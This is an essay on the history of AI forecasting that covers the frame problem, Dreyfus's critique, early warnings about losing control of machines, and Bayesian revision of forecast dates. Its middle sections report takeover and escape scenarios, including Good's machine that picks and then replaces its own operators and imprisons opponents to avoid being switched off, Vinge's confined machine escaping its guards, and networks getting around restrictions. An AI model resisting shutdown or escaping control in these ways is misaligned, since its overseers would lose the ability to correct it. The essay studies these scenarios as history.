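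STRIPS, the program that planned Shakey's actions, gave each action a list of facts to add and a list to delete, and assumed that everything else stayed the same. This shortcut worked well in a room with a few blocks. But if a robot moves a cup with a spoon in it, the spoon moves too, and the program will get this wrong unless somebody has provided for it. The conditions an action requires are just as hard to list as its effects. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. People can always think of something else that might go wrong, however long the list gets.

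Another approach was a general rule that facts persist unless something changes them. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that formal versions of this rule could fail on a short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a man called Fred. Readers conclude that Fred dies. The logic also allowed a version in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, since in either version only one fact fails to persist. Logicians later found good treatments of such cases, notably Raymond Reiter in 1991. But their work did not give robots a way to choose which of many thousands of facts deserved attention at a given moment, which people do without effort.

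### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Hubert Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that relevance was the central difficulty. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, as a consultant to evaluate its AI work under Newell and Simon.

Dreyfus first argued from the field's record. He found that game playing, problem solving and translation had early success and then stagnated, while pattern recognition had been difficult from the start. In 1960 a researcher who had built a geometry program wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but three years later they were not. Researchers defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal, and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching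 the moon.

Dreyfus then tried to explain why progress in AI had stagnated. A person betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. Dreyfus believed that people keep such possibilities at the edge of their awareness, where they can still influence what a person notices. He thought that people, unlike programs, could also tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones and leave a meaning vague until the situation required more precision.

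From this he predicted that computers could handle mechanical association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and formal problems small enough to calculate, such as checkers. He expected only limited progress on large formal problems such as chess and Go, and none on everyday activities such as understanding language. He wrote that "the boundary is near" and that significant advances beyond it would require computers "of an entirely different sort".

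Seymour Papert of MIT answered in a long and angry draft. He had an embarrassing fact on his side. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and Papert then arranged for him to play one by Richard Greenblatt, which beat him soundly. Papert also made several more general objections:

- Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work.
- He held machines to a superhuman standard, since human gamblers also overlook allergies and quarrels.
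- He drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.
- He mistook maturity for stagnation. A young field builds whole machines, while a mature one works on specific technical problems, as aircraft engineers do.

The objection about capacity has held up best and the one about maturity worst, since solving more technical problems of the same kind did not bring symbolic AI to everyday language or perception. Papert was right that gamblers miss things too, but this doesn't explain how they so often pick out the few relevant facts from so many.

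Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 report to be poor, but after reading it he concluded that its criticisms of the AI of the time were largely correct and made for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly responded to it, and often misrepresented it when they did. He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed by symbolic methods. That reading is generous, because Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer "by definition" lacks tolerance for ambiguity. Dreyfus also accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but he dismissed this as hopeless in practice.

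Read literally, Dreyfus was right about the method but wrong that digital computers could not translate or converse, since today's language models do both on such computers. He came close to the answer when he quoted Claude Shannon, who in 1961 imagined a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and in which no single component had a simple function. This describes a neural network fairly well. Shannon suspected that it might need a new type of machine, but programmers have since simulated neural networks on conventional computers.

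### Funding, rivalry and the press

People also had reasons to knowingly understate the problems. The best evidence comes from insiders such as Winston and Moravec, who described how the need for grants led people to exaggerate, and from the Strategic Computing plan, which served mainly to sell the programme.

International rivalry had affected the field before Japan's project began. In the ten years to 1964, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation. Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary, blamed the early hopes for machine translation on "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain and on wishful thinking by potential users.

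Reporters wanted drama, and they could sell a program's humiliating failure as well as a prediction that machines would soon outthink everyone. Papert complained that the *New Yorker* and other magazines had gleefully repeated the story of the child who beat the chess program.

These incentives probably explain much of the language in proposals and brochures, but they explain less well what researchers believed. Dreyfus, who had no wish to excuse the researchers, wrote that the field had fallen short of its own expectations and that outsiders had not demanded too much too soon. Simon defended his predictions in a private email forty years later, when he had no grant to win. Douglas Lenat spent decades on Cyc, which he would have been unlikely to do if he had made his claim only to raise money.

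The timing doesn't fit well with incentives as the main cause either. Commercial money and alarm about Japan peaked in the 1980s, but the boldest dates for human-level AI came from the 1950s and 1960s, when ARPA funded its main laboratories without asking for specific results. If incentives had been the main cause, the shortest forecasts should have come in the 1980s. This argument isn't conclusive, because researchers might have made such forecasts then if they hadn't just learned from their earlier failures.

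### Which problems yielded by 2026

In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two rival research programmes dating from the 1950s. Symbolic AI relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other programme simulated networks of neurons, relied on statistics and took learning as its model. Researchers eventually solved most of the problems that had blocked symbolic AI by using neural networks, once they had enough data and computing power.

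Language is the clearest case. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, an advocate of neural networks, in 1983. Wright recalls in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026) that he and most people in AI assumed people would have to build word meanings into a machine. Language models start without a dictionary, but they acquire a detailed representation of what words mean by learning to predict the next word. Hinton said in 2018 that such a system has a great deal of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people".

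Language models removed much of the difficulty of extracting knowledge from experts, because they could learn from what experts had written. They also picked up much of the common-sense knowledge that earlier systems had lacked. When asked what happens to a lit lamp when a robot moves a cup, a current language model will normally answer that the lamp stays on, though nobody wrote a rule about lamps and cups. The logicians had wanted a proof that such an answer is right, and the model doesn't provide one.

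Computer vision improved abruptly around 2012. AI as Normal Technology notes that most of the scientific ideas behind this existed in the 1980s, but that progress had to wait until researchers trained networks on graphics processors. Papert had been right to ask about machines with a million times the capacity. But in 1969 he and Minsky had published a book that proved limits on simple neural networks. Funding for such networks soon dwindled to almost nothing, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites.

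Brooks was just as sceptical in 1988. He listed neural networks as the latest fashion and mocked Bernard Widrow, a Stanford professor, for predicting in 1962 that people would soon program computers by talking to them. In a 2025 commentary, Brooks conceded that Widrow had been right about the direction. Widrow's machine had 102 adjustable weights, and he planned one with 1,500. Brooks estimated that achieving what Widrow predicted took more than a billion times as many weights and decades of work by thousands of people.

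Combinatorial explosion remains a problem and Chapman's theorems still hold, but programs have become much better at avoiding the worst cases. Go has far more legal moves per turn than chess, but in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using networks that had learned which moves were worth examining. That skill resembles a chess player's ability to notice an undefended piece, which Simon's group had tried to find by interviewing players. The problems were fundamental for symbolic AI, which needed general solutions and never found them, but a machine could acquire many human abilities without those solutions, as people do.

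The weaknesses that remain are most obvious in robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, assessed what robots could do in February 2026. Robots already delivered food in several cities and picked thousands of kinds of items in warehouses, with reliability above 99%. Most other tasks that involve handling objects were still in the laboratory. The closest any robot had come to assembling IKEA furniture was to position one type of plank while a person put in all the screws. The main obstacle was transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. For example, one company's robot could unlock a particular door with a key, but nobody had shown that it could unlock a different one.

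This is brittleness again, though milder than in Moravec's day. The same company's robots could fold laundry and tidy up in homes outside their training data. Rivière and Denain also report that the Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with single-task models in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task, which suggests that learning from large datasets is helping here too.

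Recent reviews differ on how much common sense robots now have. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025) says language and vision models give robots common-sense and social knowledge, but warns of errors and invented facts. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) lists physical common sense, including the ability to predict what an action will do, among the unsolved problems. Both can be right if models know many facts about objects from text and pictures but can't reliably apply them to the object in front of the robot.

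*Foundation Models in Robotics* also reports that performance tends to fall exponentially as a task needs more steps, though it cites work from 2023 for this, and newer models may do better. Even a small error rate at each step can cause this decline, because mistakes accumulate. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete a twenty-step task only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete it 82% of the time. Early planning programs also failed on long tasks, but they ran out of time because the possibilities multiplied.

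How much this matters for human-level AI depends on whether intellectual work requires physical skill. The position paper *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts that AI still suffers from Moravec's paradox but argues that a system can be intelligent without any intuition about the physical world. If so, a machine could do essentially all the intellectual work a person can and still be unable to assemble a dressing table. An engineer or a surgeon might reply that some of their intellectual work depends on knowing how things behave when handled.

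## Why did so few researchers study what would follow human-level AI?

A machine that could do all the intellectual work a person can might not stay at that level for long, because some of that work is designing better machines. I. J. Good had published this argument by 1965, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had given related warnings earlier, but few AI researchers in the 1980s pursued it. Most probably thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about, and because their field was known for broken promises, they had good reason to avoid talk of machines taking over. But distance doesn't explain why the field's founders also mostly neglected the consequences in the 1960s, when they thought human-level AI was near.

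### Turing and Wiener on losing control

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing pointed out that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He suggested no remedy. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning he gave that year, that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would "as a species, feel greatly humbled".

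Wiener's argument did not require a machine smarter than people. Many people believed that a machine could produce only what someone had put into it, so its makers could always control it. Wiener (1960), an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, answered this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with checkers programs that learned from their own games. After ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could clearly beat the person who had written it.

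Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but warned that they might understand it too late. In his example, the owner of an automatic bottle factory set to maximize output may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that works much faster than its operators leaves them even less time. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He compared such machines to the magic in "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

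He mainly recommended that people's understanding of their machines keep pace with the machines' performance. He was not optimistic. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. The argument in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes four steps:

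1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

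Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Every benefit he expected from the machine depends on this condition, which is easy to overlook. The passage doesn't explain how anyone would make the machine docile.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further assumption. A machine may be better than people at designing machines, yet each improvement may still be harder than the last. Suppose it designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement then levels off at about 21%. Good had considered a limit of this kind in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had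 no ceiling near the human level, and suggested that if there was one, specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

The same essay contains some of his early ideas about control. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, which he considered a possible route to world government. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, which would remove this obstacle to an intelligence explosion but leave the machine selfish.

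Good later became more worried, or at least more specific. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes a 1970 article in which Good explained why switching off a machine's power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. He argued that people should therefore watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. He called for an association to study the subject and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

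By 1982 he was less sure that the safeguards could come first. Philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years, so he suggested that people might have to build the machine first and then ask it for the answers. That would work only if the machine was already willing to help and to answer honestly, and he had raised the problem of how to build such a machine in 1970.

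Good based his 1965 paper partly on a talk he gave in January 1963 at the AI sessions of a large engineering conference, according to the acknowledgments reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. AI researchers could have heard the argument from him more than twenty years before the expert systems boom peaked.

### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who studied how machines could learn general rules from examples, put the argument in mathematical form in the middle of the boom. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) listed a series of future milestones. The first was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought would most likely take another 2 to 25 years. Machines that could improve themselves and read English might follow within five or ten years, and machines with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science might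 come a few years after that.

Adding up these figures gives a range from about 1995 to the early 2020s. Solomonoff was therefore one of the few 1980s researchers on record as seriously considering that something like human-level AI could arrive within ten years, though only in some fields and at the early end of his range.

He then asked what would happen once machines could do computer science. His model has two equations, in which *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1.

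- dc/dt = Rx. The community grows as people spend money on artificial researchers. *R* is the rate of spending.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac. The larger the community, the faster computers improve. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of the original size would double computing power per dollar every four years.

Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the squared term, a community twice as large grows much more than twice as fast, and *c* reaches infinity after a finite time. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community's capacity at the starting price, this takes about 11 years. The community doubles in about five years, grows tenfold in nearly ten, and reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the "infinity point".

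Solomonoff knew that an infinity in such a model usually means that its equations have stopped applying. He claimed only that a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely. Even this claim assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress. If discoveries become harder to find or new chip factories take years to build, growth could be much slower.

His main concern was the speed of change. He listed relativity, airplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. He thought the machines could help by predicting the effects of social policies and by explaining each new technology to people, who would be foolish to use it if they couldn't understand the explanation. He saw that publishing a prediction might make it come true, so a forecast of many injuries or a forecast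 of none could be correct, whichever was published. For such cases he wanted the machine to have "ethical guidelines", or a person to decide which prediction to publish. But he did not ask whether a machine a hundred times as productive as all computer scientists would follow the guidelines.

### Vinge, Drexler and Moravec

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, raised the subject on a scientific panel in 1982 and in a short article in *Omni*, a popular science magazine, in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". One consequence that interested him, according to the extract in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, was that novelists could no longer write realistically about the distant future unless they put a nuclear war in between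 to slow progress. The extract contains no proposal for preventing or controlling the change.

Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* was mostly about nanotechnology, the idea of building things molecule by molecule. A review from Foresight International, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, describes the book as an attempt to set an agenda for regulating a technology well before it existed. Drexler also expected superhuman AI, and he thought people could confine such machines, examine their output, and use it safely.

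Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, doubted that confining a superhuman machine would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's planning would take about half a minute of the guards' time, and Vinge thought the prisoner would eventually escape. He also doubted that rules built into the machine would help, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competitors would build unrestricted ones. Even if every government feared the outcome, he thought, the advantages of each advance would keep them moving toward it. The options he saw were to influence the starting conditions and perhaps to enhance human intelligence through networks and better interfaces. He admitted that some of these suggestions scared him too.

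Vinge complained in the same essay that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his argument. This criticism is true of the famous 1965 passage but unfair to Good's other work. In 1959, Good wrote that the outcome might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

Moravec, who expected machines to surpass people within about fifty years, was the only one of these writers who built robots for a living. In his 1988 book, he accepted that intelligent machines threatened human existence but still wanted to build them. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes him as saying that people had "very little choice" if their culture was to survive. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later destroy a civilization that had not grown large and capable enough to protect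 itself.

This reasoning supports building the machines eventually, but not in a hurry. Moravec noted that larger disasters happen less often. Our species has survived natural hazards for roughly 3,000 centuries, so the risk from them in any one century is probably well below 1%. Waiting fifty years to make the machines safer would add very little of that risk. His conclusion also depends on counting the machines as part of human culture. He thought of them as children who would first work for their parents and then make their own way while the parents faded out. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, once debated him before a German audience. As Moravec recalled it for Huxiu's account, Weizenbaum said this idea amounted to genocide against biological humans, and Moravec thought that no species lasts forever.

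### What AI researchers discussed instead

Most discussion of AI's effects was about what would happen on the way to human-level AI. Jobs were the most obvious topic. The essay after Good's in the same 1962 book, by the early AI researcher Oliver Selfridge, is about unemployment. Selfridge suggested that since being unemployed is harder than most jobs, society should pay for it accordingly, and that if the pay were high enough, people would willingly give up half of it to work. Simon also made his twenty-year prediction of 1960 while discussing jobs.

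J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote about close partnership between people and computers in 1960. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in his study of past forecasts, Licklider cited an Air Force group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected those years to be the most intellectually creative in history. So he recognized that the partnership might end, but he wrote about the years before it did.

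The large programmes of the 1980s had practical goals. Japan's planners wrote about productivity, energy and an ageing population, and DARPA's wrote about vehicles, pilots and naval battles. At the 1984 panel in Austin, the speakers argued over whether the field had promised its customers too much. Weizenbaum's objections were more fundamental, but most did not depend on superhuman AI either. In a 1976 book he argued that people should not hand computers certain work, such as that of a judge or psychotherapist, even if computers became able to do it.

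Muehlhauser's timeline gives a rough measure of how little new thinking there was about the consequences of superhuman AI. It has eight dated entries from 1956 to 1993. Three are for Good, a statistician, and two are wholly or partly about novels. Moravec is the only author who worked in an AI or robotics laboratory. Muehlhauser called the timeline incomplete, and it leaves out Solomonoff and Drexler. It also lists only new ideas, so it is a poor guide to how often people discussed old ones.

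Good himself found it curious in 1965 that his point was "made so seldom outside of science fiction". The philosopher Nick Bostrom was harsher in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, writing that the pioneers of AI had for the most part not considered that their work might be risky, and had given no serious thought to the safety of artificial minds.

Bostrom is right that few researchers studied what would follow human-level AI, and Muehlhauser's timeline shows no sign of the association that Good wanted by 1980. But Bostrom overstates how unaware researchers were. Minsky had said as early as 1961 that machines might surpass people. In Michie's 1972 survey, roughly half of those who answered called the risk of a machine takeover substantial or overwhelming, and the other half called it negligible. So some of the people who did no work on the problem had considered it, at least briefly, and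 decided that there was nothing to study.

### Was the goal too far away?

Researchers who thought human-level AI was a century away, as Minsky suggested in 1984, could reasonably leave its consequences to others. This explanation fits what leading researchers told reporters in the 1980s. It conflicts with the popular claim that they expected human-level AI within ten years, because that expectation would have given them an urgent reason to ask what came next.

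The people who wrote about the consequences in the 1980s expected superhuman AI sooner than their colleagues. Vinge wrote "soon", Drexler expected it in the near future, Solomonoff thought it could follow within a few decades, and Moravec gave it about fifty years. Four people are a small sample, and the influence may have run the other way, since someone fascinated by superhuman machines has more reason to work out when they might arrive. Still, we would expect this pattern if other researchers ignored the consequences partly because human-level AI seemed far off.

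The belief that human-level AI was far off is a much weaker explanation for the lack of research in the 1960s, when Simon, Minsky and reportedly McCarthy expected it within a generation or less. They had time to influence the outcome and enough standing to make others listen. Good, whose predicted dates were among the earliest, did write about control, but most of the founders did not treat control as a research problem.

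Expecting a long wait doesn't justify completely ignoring what would follow human-level AI. Good wrote in 1970 that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was worth considering, because the effects would be so enormous. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years implied such a chance, so anyone who believed that range should have wanted at least a few people to prepare for the early end.

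### Was human level supposed to be the end?

Bostrom's explanation was that a machine with human intelligence was already such a radical idea that people didn't think beyond it. The language of the period gives this some support. Michie's survey, Simon's 1957 address and Newell and Simon's hypothesis all described the goal by comparing machines with people, which makes human-level intelligence look like the endpoint.

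Nothing in the method suggested that a program would stop improving at human level. A chess program that plays as well as a good amateur gets better still when it runs on a faster computer. McCarthy and Fredkin both expected machines to work faster than people, and Moravec's chart of computing power continued past the human brain at the same slope. According to Huxiu's retelling, comparing the later machines with people would become as silly as describing human intelligence as that of a super-mouse.

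So prominent researchers did know that AI could advance beyond human level. The explanation is more convincing for the people who wrote plans and set targets, because a funding agency could hardly ask for more than a machine that could do what a person does. It may also apply to younger researchers, who left few records of what they thought.

### Respectability and the pull of expert systems

The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery" (quoted by Muehlhauser in the 2016 study). A researcher who wrote about machines overthrowing humanity risked being seen as a crackpot. The risk was greatest after the funding cuts of the 1970s, when researchers had to persuade sponsors that they had learned to be realistic.

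The careers of the people who spoke up fit this explanation. Turing, Wiener and Good were established mathematicians whose reputations did not depend on AI. Vinge wrote fiction, and Solomonoff worked at his own small research company rather than at a big laboratory. Moravec was the exception, and most people did not take his forecast seriously.

Some well-known researchers, however, seem not to have feared sounding strange. Minsky wrote an afterword to one of Vinge's stories in 1984, and Fredkin discussed machines surpassing people with a journalist. Both had secure positions at MIT, so they could take the risk. Their example suggests that fear of embarrassment mainly held back people without such positions, who also did most of the field's daily work.

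Solomonoff pointed to the commercial success of expert systems, which had drawn many bright graduate students away from general theory into industrial work and left too few people studying general intelligence. Someone who spent the day correcting rules about computer cabinets had little reason to think about what goals a machine smarter than its makers would have. Few people would therefore have studied the consequences of human-level AI even if nobody had feared for the field's reputation.

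### Did hand-written programs look easy to control?

In 1962, Good recalled people at computing conferences constantly repeating that a computer does only what somebody programs it to do, "except when it goes wrong". Symbolic AI made this belief more natural. Doctors could inspect MYCIN's rules, and engineers could change R1's. Someone accustomed to such programs might have assumed that a superhuman one would also have a list of goals that its programmers could read and edit.

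According to Huxiu, Moravec's gentle picture of machine children depended on the belief that people would decide every nuance of the machines' motives and write them directly into the program. Neural networks undermined this belief because they learn their abilities from data. In 2026 Moravec said that people would have to make way for the machines in any case. He had seen neural networks get around the restrictions placed on them and did not expect such restrictions to work very well.

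Yet people could take control for granted without relying on hand-written rules. Solomonoff thought learning was essential because nobody could program all the nuances of English, but he still treated his future machines as obedient advisers. Good, by contrast, expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and made its docility an explicit condition. Moravec expected machines to replace people even when he believed that people would write their motives.

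Hand-written programs were also less controllable than they looked. R1 got some orders wrong and MYCIN didn't account for the main danger of cholera, even though both followed their rules exactly. People could correct such mistakes because they had time to check the output, which was Wiener's point about the bottle factory. Writing rules by hand probably made control seem easier than it was. But this can't be the main reason so few researchers studied what would follow human-level AI, because the best-known warnings already covered why hand-written rules were no protection.

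### Superhuman AI as an ordinary subject in 2026

The idea spread mostly from outside the laboratories. Huxiu reports that in the 1990s Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and others discussed on internet mailing lists whether machines could repeatedly improve themselves, and how fast. Their expectations later reached people in Silicon Valley, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. The heads of leading AI laboratories now say openly that they may build superhuman AI, which would have been very unusual in 1984.

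Many researchers are worried as well. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Some of them may have been thinking of jobs or misuse rather than machines taking control.

Researchers in the 1980s may have said little about what would follow human-level AI because it seemed distant, or because they feared for their reputations. The openness of 2026 fits both explanations, since human-level AI now looks much closer and AI is now an established, respectable field. Both conditions changed over the same years, so we can't tell from that openness which mattered more in the 1980s.

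## Should a forecast move later each year the goal is not reached?

In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to design its own successor would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 his date for superhuman AI was about 1994. His forecast had moved back sixteen years in eight years. Whether that shows he was fooling himself depends on how probable a reasonable person should consider each later date after eight years without success.

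The rate of revision is the number of years a forecast date moves later per calendar year. The forecast date here is always the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks success is as likely as not. At a rate of 0, the date stays the same and the wait until that date shrinks by a year every year. At 1, the wait stays the same, so the goal is always, say, twenty years off. Above 1, the wait grows, as it did with Good's forecasts, which had a rate of 2. Below 0, the date moves earlier.

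### A known chance each year

Suppose the goal has the same chance r of being reached each year, and the forecaster knows r. The chance that it is still unreached after t years is about e^(−rt), which falls to one half when t = ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r. If r is 5%, the median wait is about 14 years. The formula doesn't depend on how long people have already waited, so after thirty years of failure the median wait is still about 14 years. The forecast date therefore moves one year later for each year the goal is not reached, which is a rate of revision of 1.

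A commenter on the online essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* illustrated this with someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that succeeds, the roller expects to need twenty more on average. The roller knows from the start that the last of these estimates will be too high, but can't avoid the error.

A forecaster who always says "twenty years" isn't necessarily being evasive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found in *How We're Predicting AI* that predictions most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. If the chance of AI arriving were known to be 3.5% every year, repeating "twenty years" would be justified for as long as it hadn't arrived, but nobody knows the yearly chance.

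### An unknown chance

If the yearly chance of success is unknown, a long run of failures is evidence that it is low. Suppose a forecaster in 1985 thinks a goal is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1% chance. The median date is then about 1995. The chance of ten straight years of failure is 11% if the goal is easy and 90% if it is hard. After ten such years, the forecaster should give "easy" a probability of 11%, which puts the new median date at about 2053. Correct updating has moved the date nearly sixty years later.

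A real forecaster would consider more than two possibilities. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to cover all of them. It is a family of curves over the positive numbers, with a shape a and a rate b.

1. At the start, the forecaster's beliefs about the yearly chance λ follow a gamma curve with shape a and rate b. The average of λ is a/b.
2. For any given λ, the probability of n years of failure is e^(−λn). Multiplying the curve by this gives another gamma curve, with the same shape and with b + n in place of b.
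3. Averaging e^(−λt) over the new curve gives the probability of t more years of failure, ((b + n) / (b + n + t))^a.
4. Setting this to one half gives the median wait, (b + n)(2^(1/a) − 1).

With a = 1, the second bracket equals 1, so the wait is b + n. If b = 10 and counting starts in 1985, the first forecast is 1995. If the goal has not been reached by 1995, the wait becomes 20 years and the forecast moves to 2015. If it has not been reached by 2015, the wait becomes 40 years and the forecast moves to 2055.

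Each year of failure moves the forecast date later by 2^(1/a) years, which is 2 years here. The value of b sets the length of the first wait but doesn't affect this rate. A larger a means the forecaster was surer of the yearly chance at the start. The rate is 4 at a = ½ and about 1.2 at a = 4, and as a grows it approaches 1, the rate for a known chance. The rate is always above 1, so in this model a forecaster who updates correctly lengthens the remaining wait after each year of failure.

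A forecast with a distant median can still give a fair chance of early success. The forecaster whose median in 2015 is 2055 also gives a 20% chance of success by 2025 and a 20% chance that it comes after 2175. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends reporting two such points instead of the median alone.

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used the same kind of long-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution, for a slightly different event, the moment when researchers can see clearly how much work remains. They concluded, as quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New Paper*, that such a curve should make people emphasize short-term strategies more than a less skewed curve with the same median would.

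### A date that depends on a trend

Moravec based his date on a trend in hardware and expected computers to remain too weak for decades, so anyone who agreed with him had no reason to change the date in 1995 just because human-level AI hadn't arrived. Tom Davidson makes a similar point in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He thinks extrapolating is more useful than counting failures when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving, as with the number of transistors on a chip. A date extrapolated this way has to move only if the trend changes.

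Even a good trend gives an uncertain date, so the last column of the table uses a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of five years. Of the other two columns, one uses a known chance of about 7% a year, and the other uses an unknown chance with a = 1 and b = 10.

| Forecast made in | Known chance | Unknown chance | Hardware trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1995 | 1995 | 2030 |
| 1995 | 2005 | 2015 | 2030 |
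| 2015 | 2025 | 2055 | 2030 |
| 2025 | 2035 | 2075 | 2031 |
| 2030 | 2040 | 2085 | 2033 |

Failure to reach the goal starts to affect the hardware forecast only in the 2020s. If the goal still hadn't been reached by 2040, the bell curve would put the median wait at less than a year and a half, so the forecaster would grow more confident of imminent success with each year of failure. Davidson rejects bell curves because nobody should keep growing surer of success in the next year after 500 years of sustained effort have failed. Well before then, a sensible forecaster would doubt that hardware had been the obstacle and go back to treating the chance of success as unknown.

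### Why failure alone can't bring a date closer

In none of the columns does the date move earlier. This holds for every possible forecast, as a short proof shows. Let F(t) be the probability that the forecaster originally gave to success by year t. The original median m is the year at which F(m) = ½. Now suppose year s arrives without success. The new median m′ has to split the remaining probability, 1 − F(s), in half:

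F(m′) = F(s) + (1 − F(s))/2 = ½ + F(s)/2

The result is at least one half, and F never decreases, so m′ can't come before m. For example, a forecaster who had predicted a 20% chance of success by now should move the date to the point where the original curve reaches 60%. The wait still gets shorter if the date moves later by less than the time that has passed, as in the hardware column.

A forecaster who moves a date earlier therefore needs other news, such as a solved problem, a faster trend or a large increase in funding. That news has to outweigh the evidence from the years that passed without success.

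### Subproblems found and solved

Years in which the goal is not reached often still bring news of progress. Suppose human-level AI requires researchers to solve a list of subproblems one after another, each taking c years on average. A forecaster who knows of k subproblems forecasts a wait of ck years. Over the next T years, researchers solve s of them and discover f new ones. Each discovery adds c years to the remaining wait and each solution removes c years, so the rate of revision, the number of years the forecast date moves later per year that passes, is 1 + c(f − s)/T. If researchers solve subproblems at the expected pace, s = T/c, and the rate is f/s, the number of subproblems discovered for each one solved.

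For instance, a forecaster in 1985 knows of two subproblems at five years each and names 1995. By then researchers have solved both but found four more, so the new date is 2015. That is a rate of 2, the same as in the gamma example, although here the field has made exactly the progress it expected. If researchers then solve three of the four by 2005 and find no others, the date moves up to 2010, at a rate of −0.5. (These are average waits. The medians are a little shorter.)

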